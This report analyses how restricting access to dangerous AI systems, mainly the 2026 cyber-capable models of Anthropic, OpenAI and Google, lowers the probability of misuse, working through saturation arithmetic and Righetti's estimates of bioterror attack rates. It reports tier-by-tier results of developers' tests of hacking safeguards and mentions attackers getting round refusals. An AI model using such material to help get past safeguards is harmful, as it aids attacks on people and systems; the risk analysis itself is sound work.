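# How much does restricting access to a dangerous AI system lower the probability of misuse? The arithmetic and its assumptions

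## What does it mean to restrict access to a dangerous AI capability?

Restricting access to an AI system means limiting who can use it, or who can use all of its abilities, in the hope of keeping the most dangerous ones from people who would do harm with them. The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did this in 2026, mainly because their newest models had become very good at finding flaws in software. The skill that helps a bank's engineer repair its systems can also help a thief break into them. Similarly, a model that helps researchers understand a disease may also help someone who wants to spread one.

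### Misuse, access and risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes. Its example is a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance, that is an accident, because no user intended the harm. Restricting who may use a system mainly affects the risk of misuse, because that risk comes from the user.

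A person has access to a capability if they can direct the system to perform the task and receive the result. A nurse with a free chatbot account has access to the chatbot, but not to the capabilities it refuses to use for her. A system's access population, N, is the number of people who can use it.

The baseline risk, B, is the yearly risk that would exist without the AI system in question. For example, criminals were breaking into hospital networks before any chatbot could write code, and they would continue if a particular model were unavailable. B reflects whatever help attackers already get from textbooks, search engines and other AI systems.

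Uplift is how much using the system increases a person's ability to carry out an attack. If someone has a 1% chance of breaking into a hospital's network alone and a 5% chance with a model's help, the uplift is four percentage points. An expert who would have succeeded anyway gets almost no uplift, and a complete novice may also get almost none if the model's help isn't enough for him to succeed.

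The added risk, U, is the yearly risk that a system adds across the world if everyone can use it. It depends both on uplift, which describes one person, and on how many people would use the system to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals is 2% a year without a certain model and 3% if anyone can use it. Then B is 2% and U is one percentage point. A perfect restriction on the model would lower the total only to 2%, a fall of a third. So a claim that a restriction makes misuse a thousand times less likely can only be about the added percentage point.

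### Forms of restriction

Developers usually test a model before they restrict access to it. At Google DeepMind, according to Shah and colleagues, testers give the model tasks that stand in for a harmful capability, and the company adds safeguards if the score suggests that the model could do serious damage. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call limits of this kind "capabilities interventions", because they act before a malicious person has the means to do harm. Later measures, such as taking down a faked video or prosecuting the person who made it, are more precisely targeted, while limits on the capability tend to hinder legitimate users as well.

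The strictest option is not to release a model at all. Anderljung and Hazell think this is right for systems designed to cause harm, and possibly for some general-purpose systems if dangerous abilities keep emerging in them. Even then, the access population is not zero, because the developer's staff can still use the model.

Most restrictions stop short of that and depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and a developer who has published them cannot take them back. Anderljung and Hazell therefore propose that developers keep the weights of high-risk systems to themselves and let people use the systems under the developer's control, which they call structured access. Identity checks and refusals are of little use once the weights are out of the developer's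 control, which is why Shah and colleagues include protection against theft as well as access rules in their plan. Identity checks and refusals also help less if a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and adds more people over weeks or months. This delays wider access but may not reduce the number of people who eventually get it.

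Trusted access gives a system, or a less restricted version of it, only to users whom the developer has vetted. Google's Fairwind Program vets organisations, confines use to approved teams and forbids partners to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the three tiers that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had since October 2026. The Defense tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply for this tier, according to an Anthropic support page. The Red Team tier, open only to organisations, adds authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and serves a small group that tests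 safety-critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this group.

Developers often pair trusted access with a public version of the same model that refuses some requests. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work" (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), while vetted users face fewer blocks. Under this arrangement, nearly everyone can use the model, but only a few can use its dangerous capabilities.

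*Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes a test that shows how much the versions differ. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, under each tier's safeguards. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked every task at the first prompt. Under Defense access, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of the 50, about the same rate as with no safeguards.

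OpenAI's own figures show a similar gap. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the public model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of sensitive security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95.0%. The figure for Daybreak Blue, the more basic tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted defenders, was 2.0%. On this measure, then, some vetted users could do scarcely more than the public.

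Both sets of numbers come from the developers, and TechRadar could not verify OpenAI's. The numbers also don't show how well the refusals would hold against a determined attacker, who Shah and colleagues warn may put in much more effort than a company's testers. But they do show that N depends on the version of the model and its safeguards. The same model can have an access population of many millions for writing letters and a few thousand for breaking into computers.

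### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic made the first of the year's large restricted releases, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to an initial group of roughly 50 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said it was holding back a general release of such abilities because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

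OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was first available to an even smaller group. On 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, the company limited the model to roughly 20 government-approved customers, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of their release to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A restriction can therefore come from a government's order as well as a developer's judgement, and it can sort people by nationality instead of trustworthiness.

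OpenAI called its limit on Sol temporary, and by 10 August Sol was the company's most powerful publicly available model, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Google's limit on Gemini 4 Argon was also temporary, but shorter. On 30 September Google released the model only to a small group of testers, trusted partners and government users. Two weeks later it opened access to paying developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers of its two paid consumer plans, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

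Such short restrictions reduce yearly risk only slightly. Two weeks are about 4% of a year, and the six and a half weeks between 26 June and 10 August are about 12% (own calculation from the dates). If attackers were equally likely to strike at any time, and the full added risk returned on the day of general release, even a perfect restriction would remove no more than that share of the first year's added risk. It could remove more if defenders used the interval to repair the flaws the model finds.

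The restrictions on the most capable cyber versions have lasted longer. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that when Google opened Argon to paying users, it reserved a version with specialised security capabilities for vetted defenders. The article also reports that Google said it would admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, starting with Daybreak participants, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Astra was rated Critical, the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities.

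On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised research into software flaws. Riley (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that OpenAI first gave it to a select group within Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive-style testing, and planned to extend it to the whole tier over the following weeks. At the same time, OpenAI was widening early access to Astra under Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers.

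Anthropic also still restricted access to its Mythos models at the end of November. *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026), dated 30 November, offers Mythos 5.2 to security teams in American government bodies, but only after verification. Far more people were eligible for access by then than in April. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities eventually.

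### Customers and people

Nearly all these figures count customers, and a customer is often a company. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites a Financial Times report that Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange and NATO were among the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June. An organisation of that size may have thousands of staff who could in principle use the model, or it may confine the model to one small team. Booz Allen, a consultancy in the same programme, had a single analyst review eight production systems with Mythos Preview in twelve days, according to Anthropic's November article. For Daybreak, OpenAI gives a rough count of people. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, a second-hand source, reports the company's claim that "thousands" of security professionals take part.

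Products that contain a restricted model make N even harder to count. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was now in the company's own code-scanning product and would soon appear in partners' security tools. OpenAI lets approved firms such as Cisco and Cloudflare build its cyber capabilities into what they sell. A client of such a firm may benefit from the model without being able to direct it, so he belongs in N only if the tool lets him set the model a task of his own choosing.

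The headcount cut, the factor by which the access population shrinks, can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on how many people each customer lets in. The table is this report's own calculation, taking ChatGPT's public to be its 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 and comparing it with the 20 customers who first had GPT-5.6 Sol. The values in the first column are assumptions.

| People with access at each customer | Access population (N) | Headcount cut |
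|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 million |
| 100 | 2,000 | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 6,000 |

The starting figure is also uncertain. It should count only the people who would have had access without the restriction, and a new model often goes only to paying users, as Argon did in October. If only one in twenty of ChatGPT's weekly users would have received Sol on general release, every figure in the last column must be divided by 20, and the lowest becomes 300. A thousandfold cut, say from 100 million people to 100,000, is therefore a moderate case.

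If the number of people with access to a dangerous capability falls a thousandfold, by how much does the probability of a catastrophe fall? Even if we knew exactly how many people had access before and after the restriction, we would not know how many of them would ever attempt an attack, or whether the restriction shut those people out.

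## How does a smaller number of users turn into a lower probability of attack?

Suppose for now that everyone with access to a system is equally likely to attack with it, and that a restriction excludes people at random. The simplest estimate is then that risk falls in proportion to the number of users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies this reasoning to engineered pandemics, describing their chance as "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access" to make the pathogen. It cites an estimate of 30,000 such people and argues that AI assistants could raise that number, and the risk with it, by orders of magnitude. By the same reasoning, cutting the number by a factor of a thousand would make a pandemic a thousand times less likely. This is nearly right if an attack was unlikely to begin with, but it can be badly wrong if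 an attack was likely.

### From one person to many

The calculation starts with a single person. The attack rate, r, is the probability that he attempts a given kind of attack in a year. The success probability, s, is the probability that an attempt causes the harm in question. The probability that he tries and succeeds is r × s, or rs. If one person in a million tries each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, rs is 1 in 100 million.

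The chance that he does not carry out a successful attack is 1 − rs. If two people act independently, the chance that neither does is (1 − rs) × (1 − rs), and for N people it is (1 − rs)^N. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − rs)^N

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Adding the ten chances gives the average number of successful attacks a year, which is one, rather than the probability of an attack. The average is one even though some years have no attacks, because others have two or three.

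This average is the expected attacks, λ (the Greek letter lambda), and it equals N × r × s. When rs is tiny, the natural logarithm of 1 − rs is almost exactly −rs, so (1 − rs)^N is almost exactly e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one success is then

1 − e^(−λ)

If λ is also small, e^(−λ) is close to 1 − λ, so the probability is close to λ. A λ of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%, and a λ of 0.1 gives 9.5%, but a λ of 1 gives 63%, not 100%. Since λ is proportional to N, the probability is roughly proportional to N only while λ is well below 1.

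### Saturation

If rs is 1 in 100 million a year, an invented figure, and N is the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, then λ is 12. We calculated the table from these two inputs.

| Headcount cut | Access population (N) | Expected attacks a year (λ) | Probability of at least one success in a year | Effect of the latest tenfold cut on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 billion | 12 | 99.999% | |
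| 10 | 120 million | 1.2 | 70% | 1.4 times lower |
| 100 | 12 million | 0.12 | 11% | 6.2 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 0.012 | 1.2% | 9.5 times lower |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 0.0012 | 0.12% | 9.9 times lower |

The first tenfold cut shuts out more than a billion people, yet an attack remains more likely than not, because stopping one attacker prevents the catastrophe only if nobody else would have succeeded that year. When λ is 12, the chance that everyone else fails is about 6 in a million, so stopping one attacker almost never prevents the catastrophe. When λ is 1.2, the chance is 30%, and when λ is 0.12, it is 89%. The probability of attack therefore barely falls at first, and it starts to fall in proportion to the number of users only after a cut has removed most of the surplus attackers.

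The full thousandfold cut makes an attack about 84 times less likely, but a developer who stopped after the first step would see little benefit and might wrongly conclude that restricting access does not work.

The same limit applies to the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, which concerns a rise in the number of capable people rather than a fall. Suppose their 30,000 experts together pose a 0.1% yearly risk, and AI gives the same skills to more people who are just as likely to attack. With 3 million such people, the risk is 9.5%, close to the hundredfold rise that proportionality implies. With 30 million, it is 63%, well short of a thousandfold rise. With 300 million, a proportional rise would give an impossible probability of 1,000%, while the formula gives 99.995% (own calculation).

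### Waiting times in Sotos's model

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many of its members could destroy it, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. It generalises a 2013 model by Cooper, in which each member of a large population has a small yearly chance of releasing a biological agent.

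In Sotos's model, E is the number of "entities" (individuals, coalitions or states) that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the yearly probability that a given entity triggers it. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). E corresponds to N in this report, and P to rs. Sotos assumes that the weapon never fails, so his success probability is 1. His P also covers more than misuse, since it includes accidents and incompetence as well as hatred and greed.

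Sotos mainly calculates waiting times. The median time to the end is about 0.7/(E × P) years, and the mean is just under 1/(E × P). Both are inversely proportional to E, however large E × P is, so they do not saturate. With the inputs from the table above, the median wait for a first successful attack is three weeks if 1.2 billion people have access, seven months after a tenfold cut, and 58 years after a thousandfold cut (own calculation). The tenfold cut makes the wait ten times longer, but the yearly probability hardly reflects this because seven months is still less than a year.

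A yearly figure can also make a restriction look safer than it is. At 1.2% a year, the chance of at least one success over a decade is 11%. The 58-year median assumes the access population never grows. Sotos calculates that a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if E grows by 1% a year. Programmes for vetted users can grow much faster, as Project Glasswing did in its first two months.

To estimate E for biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He concedes that far fewer people were engineering organisms, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If P were 1 in 10 million, civilisation would then have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years. With a million capable people and a P of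 1 in a billion, which he calls optimistic, civilisation's median survival time is about 700 years.

The accuracy of these results depends on P, for which Sotos has no measurement. If P is a hundred times higher than he supposes, every waiting time is a hundred times shorter. His bibliographic search gives a rough idea of how many people might have the skill, but not of how many would use it to kill.

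### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

Saturation matters most when a single successful attack would cause the whole catastrophe. If one attack would end civilisation, further attacks would add no harm, so the probability of at least one success is the right quantity to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues have such harms in mind when they warn that it takes only one individual to cause significant devastation.

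Most crime is different because its harms add up. The relevant measure is then the expected total, which falls in proportion to N even when λ is large. Suppose that 100 million people can use a model to break into bank accounts, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so successfully in a year. The expected number of break-ins is 10,000. Cutting the number of users by a factor of 1,000 lowers it to 10. The probability of at least one break-in falls only from virtually 100% to 99.995%, but 99.9% of the people who would have been robbed keep their money (own calculation).

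The expected total is not always enough to compare the two kinds of harm. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns a particle accelerator, compares a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people with the certain death of 120. Both have an expected toll of 120 deaths, and the paper argues that the small chance of catastrophe is at least as bad because rational people are normally averse to risk. Someone who accepts this would pay more to prevent one enormous attack than to prevent small ones with the same expected number of deaths.

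Some catastrophes require many successful attacks, while others require only one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomb would destroy a city, but it would take hundreds to devastate civilisation, which he defines as killing at least 15% of humanity or halving the world economy for more than a decade. He expects that hundreds of people would use these bombs without needing to coordinate. He contrasts this with a biological weapon that is harder to make, requiring a five-person team and a year of work, but would kill billions after a single release.

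If a catastrophe requires many successful attacks, restricting access can reduce its probability by a much larger factor than it reduces the number of users. Suppose it takes ten or more successful attacks in one year. If λ is 12, the probability of that is 76%. After a tenfold cut in users, λ is 1.2, and the probability falls to less than one in a million (own calculation, assuming independent attackers). The same cut lowers the probability of at least one successful attack by less than a third.

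Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. At exactly one in a million, 1.2 billion people with access would include about 1,200 such people. If access were cut a thousandfold at random, an average of 1.2 of them would remain, with a 70% chance of at least one (own calculation). That cut might be enough to prevent a catastrophe that needs hundreds of bombers, but not one that a single attacker can cause. The one-in-a-million figure is Bostrom's guess about human nature, and estimates of how many people would attempt a particular attack in a given year can be much lower.

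### When nobody knows the rate

Each calculation so far has used a single value for rs, but an estimator may not know rs to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose that 100 million people have access, and that rs is equally likely to be 1 in a billion, 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100,000. The estimator should calculate the probability of attack for each rate and average the results, as in the table, which shows the effect of cutting the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand (own calculation).

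| Yearly chance per person (rs) | λ before the cut | Probability before | λ after the cut | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | about 100% | 1 | 63% |
| Average | 337 | 70% | 0.34 | 21% |

The average number of attacks falls a thousandfold, but the average probability of an attack falls only from 70% to 21%, or 3.3 times. Under the middle rate alone, the probability would fall a hundredfold. Almost all of the remaining 21% comes from the highest rate, at which an attack is more likely than not even with 100,000 users.

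Uncertainty about the rate causes this problem only when some plausible rates lead to saturation, where an attack is already close to certain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) estimates the yearly probability that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. Its central estimate is 0.15% without advanced AI help and about 1% with it, and the 90% credible interval for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Throughout that interval, risk is nearly proportional to the number of users. If 0.15%, 1% and 13% get equal weight, and all of the risk is assumed to depend on access (which ignores the risk that exists without advanced AI), a thousandfold cut in users lowers the average probability by a factor of about 940 (own calculation). Exact proportionality would lower it by a factor of 1,000.

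Bostrom uses a similar argument to show that making people less destructive might help little. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to use weapons of mass destruction, would lower the risk from easily made weapons of this kind by only 5% or 10%. His argument rests on uncertainty about how many attackers a catastrophe would require. If a new weapon is about as likely to kill a million people per user as ten million, a hundred million or a billion, the number of users needed could vary by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing users prevents a catastrophe only in the narrow range of cases where the original number would be enough and half of it would not.

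His percentages follow if the existing residual is large enough for a catastrophe and the number actually needed is equally likely to fall in any of the three orders of magnitude below it. Halving the residual then removes 10% of the risk, or 5% if the range is six orders of magnitude wide. The same reasoning gives a larger reduction when applied to access instead of motives, because developers can cut the number of users by much more than half. A random thousandfold cut would remove half of the risk over the wider range and all of it over the narrower one (own calculation).

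Sotos writes that if P varies around a mean, civilisation will end sooner than his model predicts. This is true if P varies between people. Suppose each of a million people has a one in a million chance of attacking successfully this year. The probability of at least one success is 63%. If instead one of them is certain to succeed and the rest are harmless, the average chance per person is the same, but the probability of at least one success is 100%.

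Uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares has the opposite effect and lowers the probability of an attack. Suppose it is equally likely that all million people are harmless or that each has a two in a million chance of attacking. The average per person is again one in a million, but the probability of at least one attack is now only 43% (own calculation). This is because the dangerous case can produce several attacks, and those after the first add to the average without making it more likely that an attack happens at all. Sotos's results are therefore a best case only in assuming that people don't differ, and uncertainty about P could make the probability lower still.

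The calculation itself may also be wrong, and *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows how to account for that. The total probability of a disaster is the probability if the safety argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the probability if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. The paper puts the chance of a flaw above one in a thousand for many arguments.

This limits how small a risk anyone can credibly claim after restricting access. Suppose a developer expects a thousandfold cut in users to lower a yearly risk from 1% to 0.001%. If the chance that this reasoning is mistaken and the risk is still 1% is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 0.002%, twice what the developer claims. If that chance is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about 0.011%, and the cut has lowered it by a factor of about 91 instead of 1,000 (own calculation).

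### Attackers who influence one another

All of these formulas assume that, given the rate, one person's attack is independent of another's. Sotos states this assumption openly. Other papers don't commit to a formula. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, writes the risk of misuse as a function of four factors but doesn't specify the function. This is cautious, but it means you can't use it to calculate how much reducing the number of users lowers the risk.

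Independence fails when a common cause moves many people at once. A war, a new ideology or a widely shared way round a model's safeguards could raise everyone's r in the same year. Suppose that λ is 0.1 in nine years out of ten, and that a wave of violence raises it to 11.1 in the tenth. The long-run average is still 1.2 attacks a year, as in the second row of the first table, but because the attacks are concentrated in one year, the probability of at least one in a randomly chosen year is 19% rather than 70%. Cutting the number of users tenfold lowers that probability to 7.6%. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.4, compared with 6.2 if the risk were steady (own calculation). The reduction is smaller because an attack in the wave year is almost certain before the cut and still 67% likely after it.

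Imitation works differently, because it needs a first attack to imitate. Bostrom thinks that after one city had been destroyed, people everywhere would see destroying a city as something a person could do, and that this would make further attacks more likely. He offers no data. If he is right, imitation increases the number of attacks that follow the first success but doesn't change the probability of that first success, unless failed attempts inspire people too.

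Imitation also makes cutting the number of users more valuable for harms that add up, because imitators need access too. Suppose that λ is 12 before any imitation, and that each success inspires half a further success on average. The 12 successes lead to 6 more, those to 3 more, and so on, for a total of 24. After a tenfold cut in users, there are 1.2 initial successes on average, and each inspires only 0.05 more because a tenth as many people can copy it. The total is about 1.26, which is 19 times smaller (own calculation). If each success inspired one or more others on average, the chain would continue until attackers ran out or defences improved.

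An attack might also make later ones harder, by alarming governments or prompting companies to repair their systems. Sotos leaves out the effect of near misses. This follows partly from how he defines his model, in which the first trigger ends civilisation and nobody is left to react. Someone who applies his formula to smaller attacks would need to account for how people react to them.

Cutting the number of users does not cut the number of groups with access by the same factor. Sotos counts a coalition as one entity, and Righetti counts up to five people acting together as a "lone wolf", whereas an AI developer counts or estimates individual users. If a group needs only one member with access, its chance of keeping access rises with its size. A random thousandfold cut in users leaves access to one lone individual in a thousand, but to about one five-person group in 200 and one fifty-person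 group in 20 (own calculation). The cut is even less effective if the group can choose which of its members applies.

Users who act independently may still differ in how dangerous they are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models rivals in a contest over advanced AI, gives each rival its own probability of causing a disaster. The probability that none of them causes one is the product of their individual probabilities of not causing one. The paper also considers a case in which only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster. In that case, adding rivals who are just as careful as the others does not change the probability of disaster. The product fits the users of an AI system better, because a user can attack without winning a contest.

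When people differ, λ is the sum of the product rs for each person. If all of the danger comes from 100 people among 100 million, excluding the other 99,999,900 reduces the number of users by a factor of a million but does not change λ.

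## How many people would attempt an attack, and who are they?

Police records give the attack rate, r, for ordinary crimes. In the United States, there are 50 to 80 homicides a year per million people. Nobody can measure the rate of attempts to start an epidemic this way, because very few terrorists have tried and none has succeeded. Analysts have to infer it from similar events.

Righetti estimates the "radicalization rate" in four ways. He defines it as the probability that a person spends at least a month of a given year on a serious, sustained effort to make an epidemic weapon. An attack rate depends on how hard the attack is as well as on how many people want to carry it out. Some people would tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing, fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would work for weeks to bring it about. Bostrom guesses that more than one person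 in a million would destroy civilisation if they already had an easy weapon. The rate for people who must build one first should be well below his guess.

### Four estimates of one rate

All four methods give a rate of attempts per million person-years. A person-year is one person over one year, so 20 million people over 30 years make 600 million person-years.

One method is to count past attempts. A database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people sought biological agents other than toxins. About half of these people seem to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If the world had about 21 million such graduates throughout, the rate was about 0.01 per million graduates a year. But many of these people may not have wanted to cause an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, who built a second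 database for Righetti, therefore judged which attackers since 1970 would have sought an epidemic weapon if the biology of their time had allowed it. She found one strong candidate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, and counted them as about 2.5 cases in all, which gives a rate of 0.002 per million. Righetti settles on two events in 30 years and a rate of 0.01, but two events among 20 million graduates over 30 years is only 0.003 per million a year (own calculation).

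Other kinds of rare violence have better records and can serve as a comparison. Six commercial pilots tried to kill themselves and their passengers between 1970 and 2024, or one per 3 million pilots a year. The United States had 158 public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or one per 66 million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than either, but he worries that databases miss many attempts. As a compromise, he assumes it is about as common as plots to assassinate American presidents. There have been 32 such plots since the Second World War, which he converts to a rate of about one per 10 million.

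That conversion appears to be wrong. He puts the average adult population at 175 million over 79 years, or 13.8 billion person-years. Thirty-two plots is therefore about 0.002 per million person-years, roughly a fortieth of the 0.1 figure (own calculation). His appendix supports the lower figure, giving one plot per 400 million people a year. With this correction, presidential plots and Hadshar's case histories give almost the same rate.

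A third estimate starts from beliefs. Righetti considers people who think that humanity is evil, that the world must end before it can be saved, or that industrial society must collapse. From the size of online forums, he guesses that between 0.05% and 0.5% of American adults hold a belief whose extreme version could justify an epidemic. He then multiplies this by three further guesses:

- Between 2% and 8% of these people support the violent version, as in polls about suicide bombing and political murder. He allows for up to four times as many, because the beliefs are extreme to begin with.
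- Between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of those supporters act on it in a given year, which is roughly how often jihadists, the far right and radical environmentalists do.
- Between 10% and 50% of those who act would choose an epidemic.

The result is between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, with a median of about one attempt every ten years in the United States. He treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out people without an ideology. The man who shot at Donald Trump in 2024, for example, had no clear political motive.

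Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. They asked what share of people with a PhD in laboratory biology, and what share of STEM graduates, would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. The answers ran from 1 to 100 per million for the PhDs and from 0.01 to 100 per million for the STEM graduates, though two respondents said 1 in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats the survey as an upper bound.

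The table shows how many attempts each figure implies among the roughly 20 million STEM graduates worldwide who could afford the equipment (the third column is our calculation).

| Method | Attempts per million people a year | Attempts by 20 million STEM graduates | Righetti's use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 0.01 | One every 5 years | Estimate |
| Other rare violence | 0.1 (0.002 if corrected) | 2 a year (one every 25 years) | Estimate |
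| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | One every 2,500 years to one every 5 years | Lower bound |
| Survey | 0.01 to 100 | One every 5 years to 2,000 a year | Upper bound |

Righetti gives the survey less weight than the other methods. He settles on annual rates per million people of 0.3 for biology PhDs (90% credible interval 0.03 to 3), 0.03 for STEM graduates (0.003 to 0.3) and 0.01 for everyone else (also 0.003 to 0.3). Each interval spans a factor of 100.

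Even these intervals may be too narrow. In his appendix, Righetti averages the evidence from past incidents and from beliefs and gets 1 in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which is one-thirtieth of the rate he uses for STEM graduates. The STEM rate is also twice the rate of public mass shootings among American adults, although he thinks mass shootings are much more common. The rates can be reconciled with his view if most people who spend a month on an epidemic weapon give up or fail unnoticed, since mass shootings are counted only after they happen.

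Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) also gave their own estimates. The median superforecaster's range for STEM graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times higher than his. But the reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning, so their rough agreement with him supports his estimate less than eleven independent estimates would.

As long as attacks are rare, a random cut in users lowers the added risk by about the same factor whatever the attack rate. But the rate determines how much risk there is to remove. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, 20 million people with access would make six attempts a year, and a thousandfold cut in users would prevent nearly all of them. At 0.001 per million, they would make one attempt in 50 years, and the same cut would prevent that one (own calculation).

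### How much two cases can show

Even if the record were complete and exactly two attempts took place in 30 years, the true average for such a period could be quite different from two, because rare events happen irregularly. A count of two is compatible with a true average between about 0.2 and 7 (own calculation, the exact 95% interval for a Poisson count). If the average were 7.2, there would be a one in 40 chance of seeing two or fewer attempts, and the chance of seeing two or more would be the same if the average were 0.24.

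For 20 million STEM graduates over 30 years, this works out to between 0.0004 and 0.012 attempts per million graduates a year. Righetti's chosen rate of 0.03 is above that range and implies 18 attempts in 30 years. His appendix also gives a rate of 0.001, which is within the range and implies 0.6 attempts. The higher rate can be right only if most attempts are missing from the record.

The count also rests on judgement, because Hadshar had to decide what groups would have done with technology they did not have. If she had ruled out most of her six possible cases, or if one more cult had left a clearer statement of its aims, the estimate would have changed by half or more.

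### Attempts nobody recorded

The record is probably incomplete. Databases of terrorism may leave out plots that police foiled or that the plotters abandoned. American state and local authorities do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop themselves, and police sometimes prefer not to publicise a case. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin, for which the public record has about eight American incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than 10 people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the record leaves out at least 29 cases in every 30.

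If the same were true of epidemic weapons, the two known cases would represent about 60, and the rate for STEM graduates would be 0.1 per million (own calculation). But ricin may be a poor guide because it is a far less ambitious weapon and probably attracts many more people who dabble and stop. The specialists' figure is also an impression rather than a count, and Righetti notes that government agencies with private information are better placed to check it.

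Databases undercount attackers in recent years because arrests often come years after preparation begins. American lone attackers stay free for an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, according to research that Righetti cites. Someone who started preparing in 2024 might therefore not enter any database until 2029.

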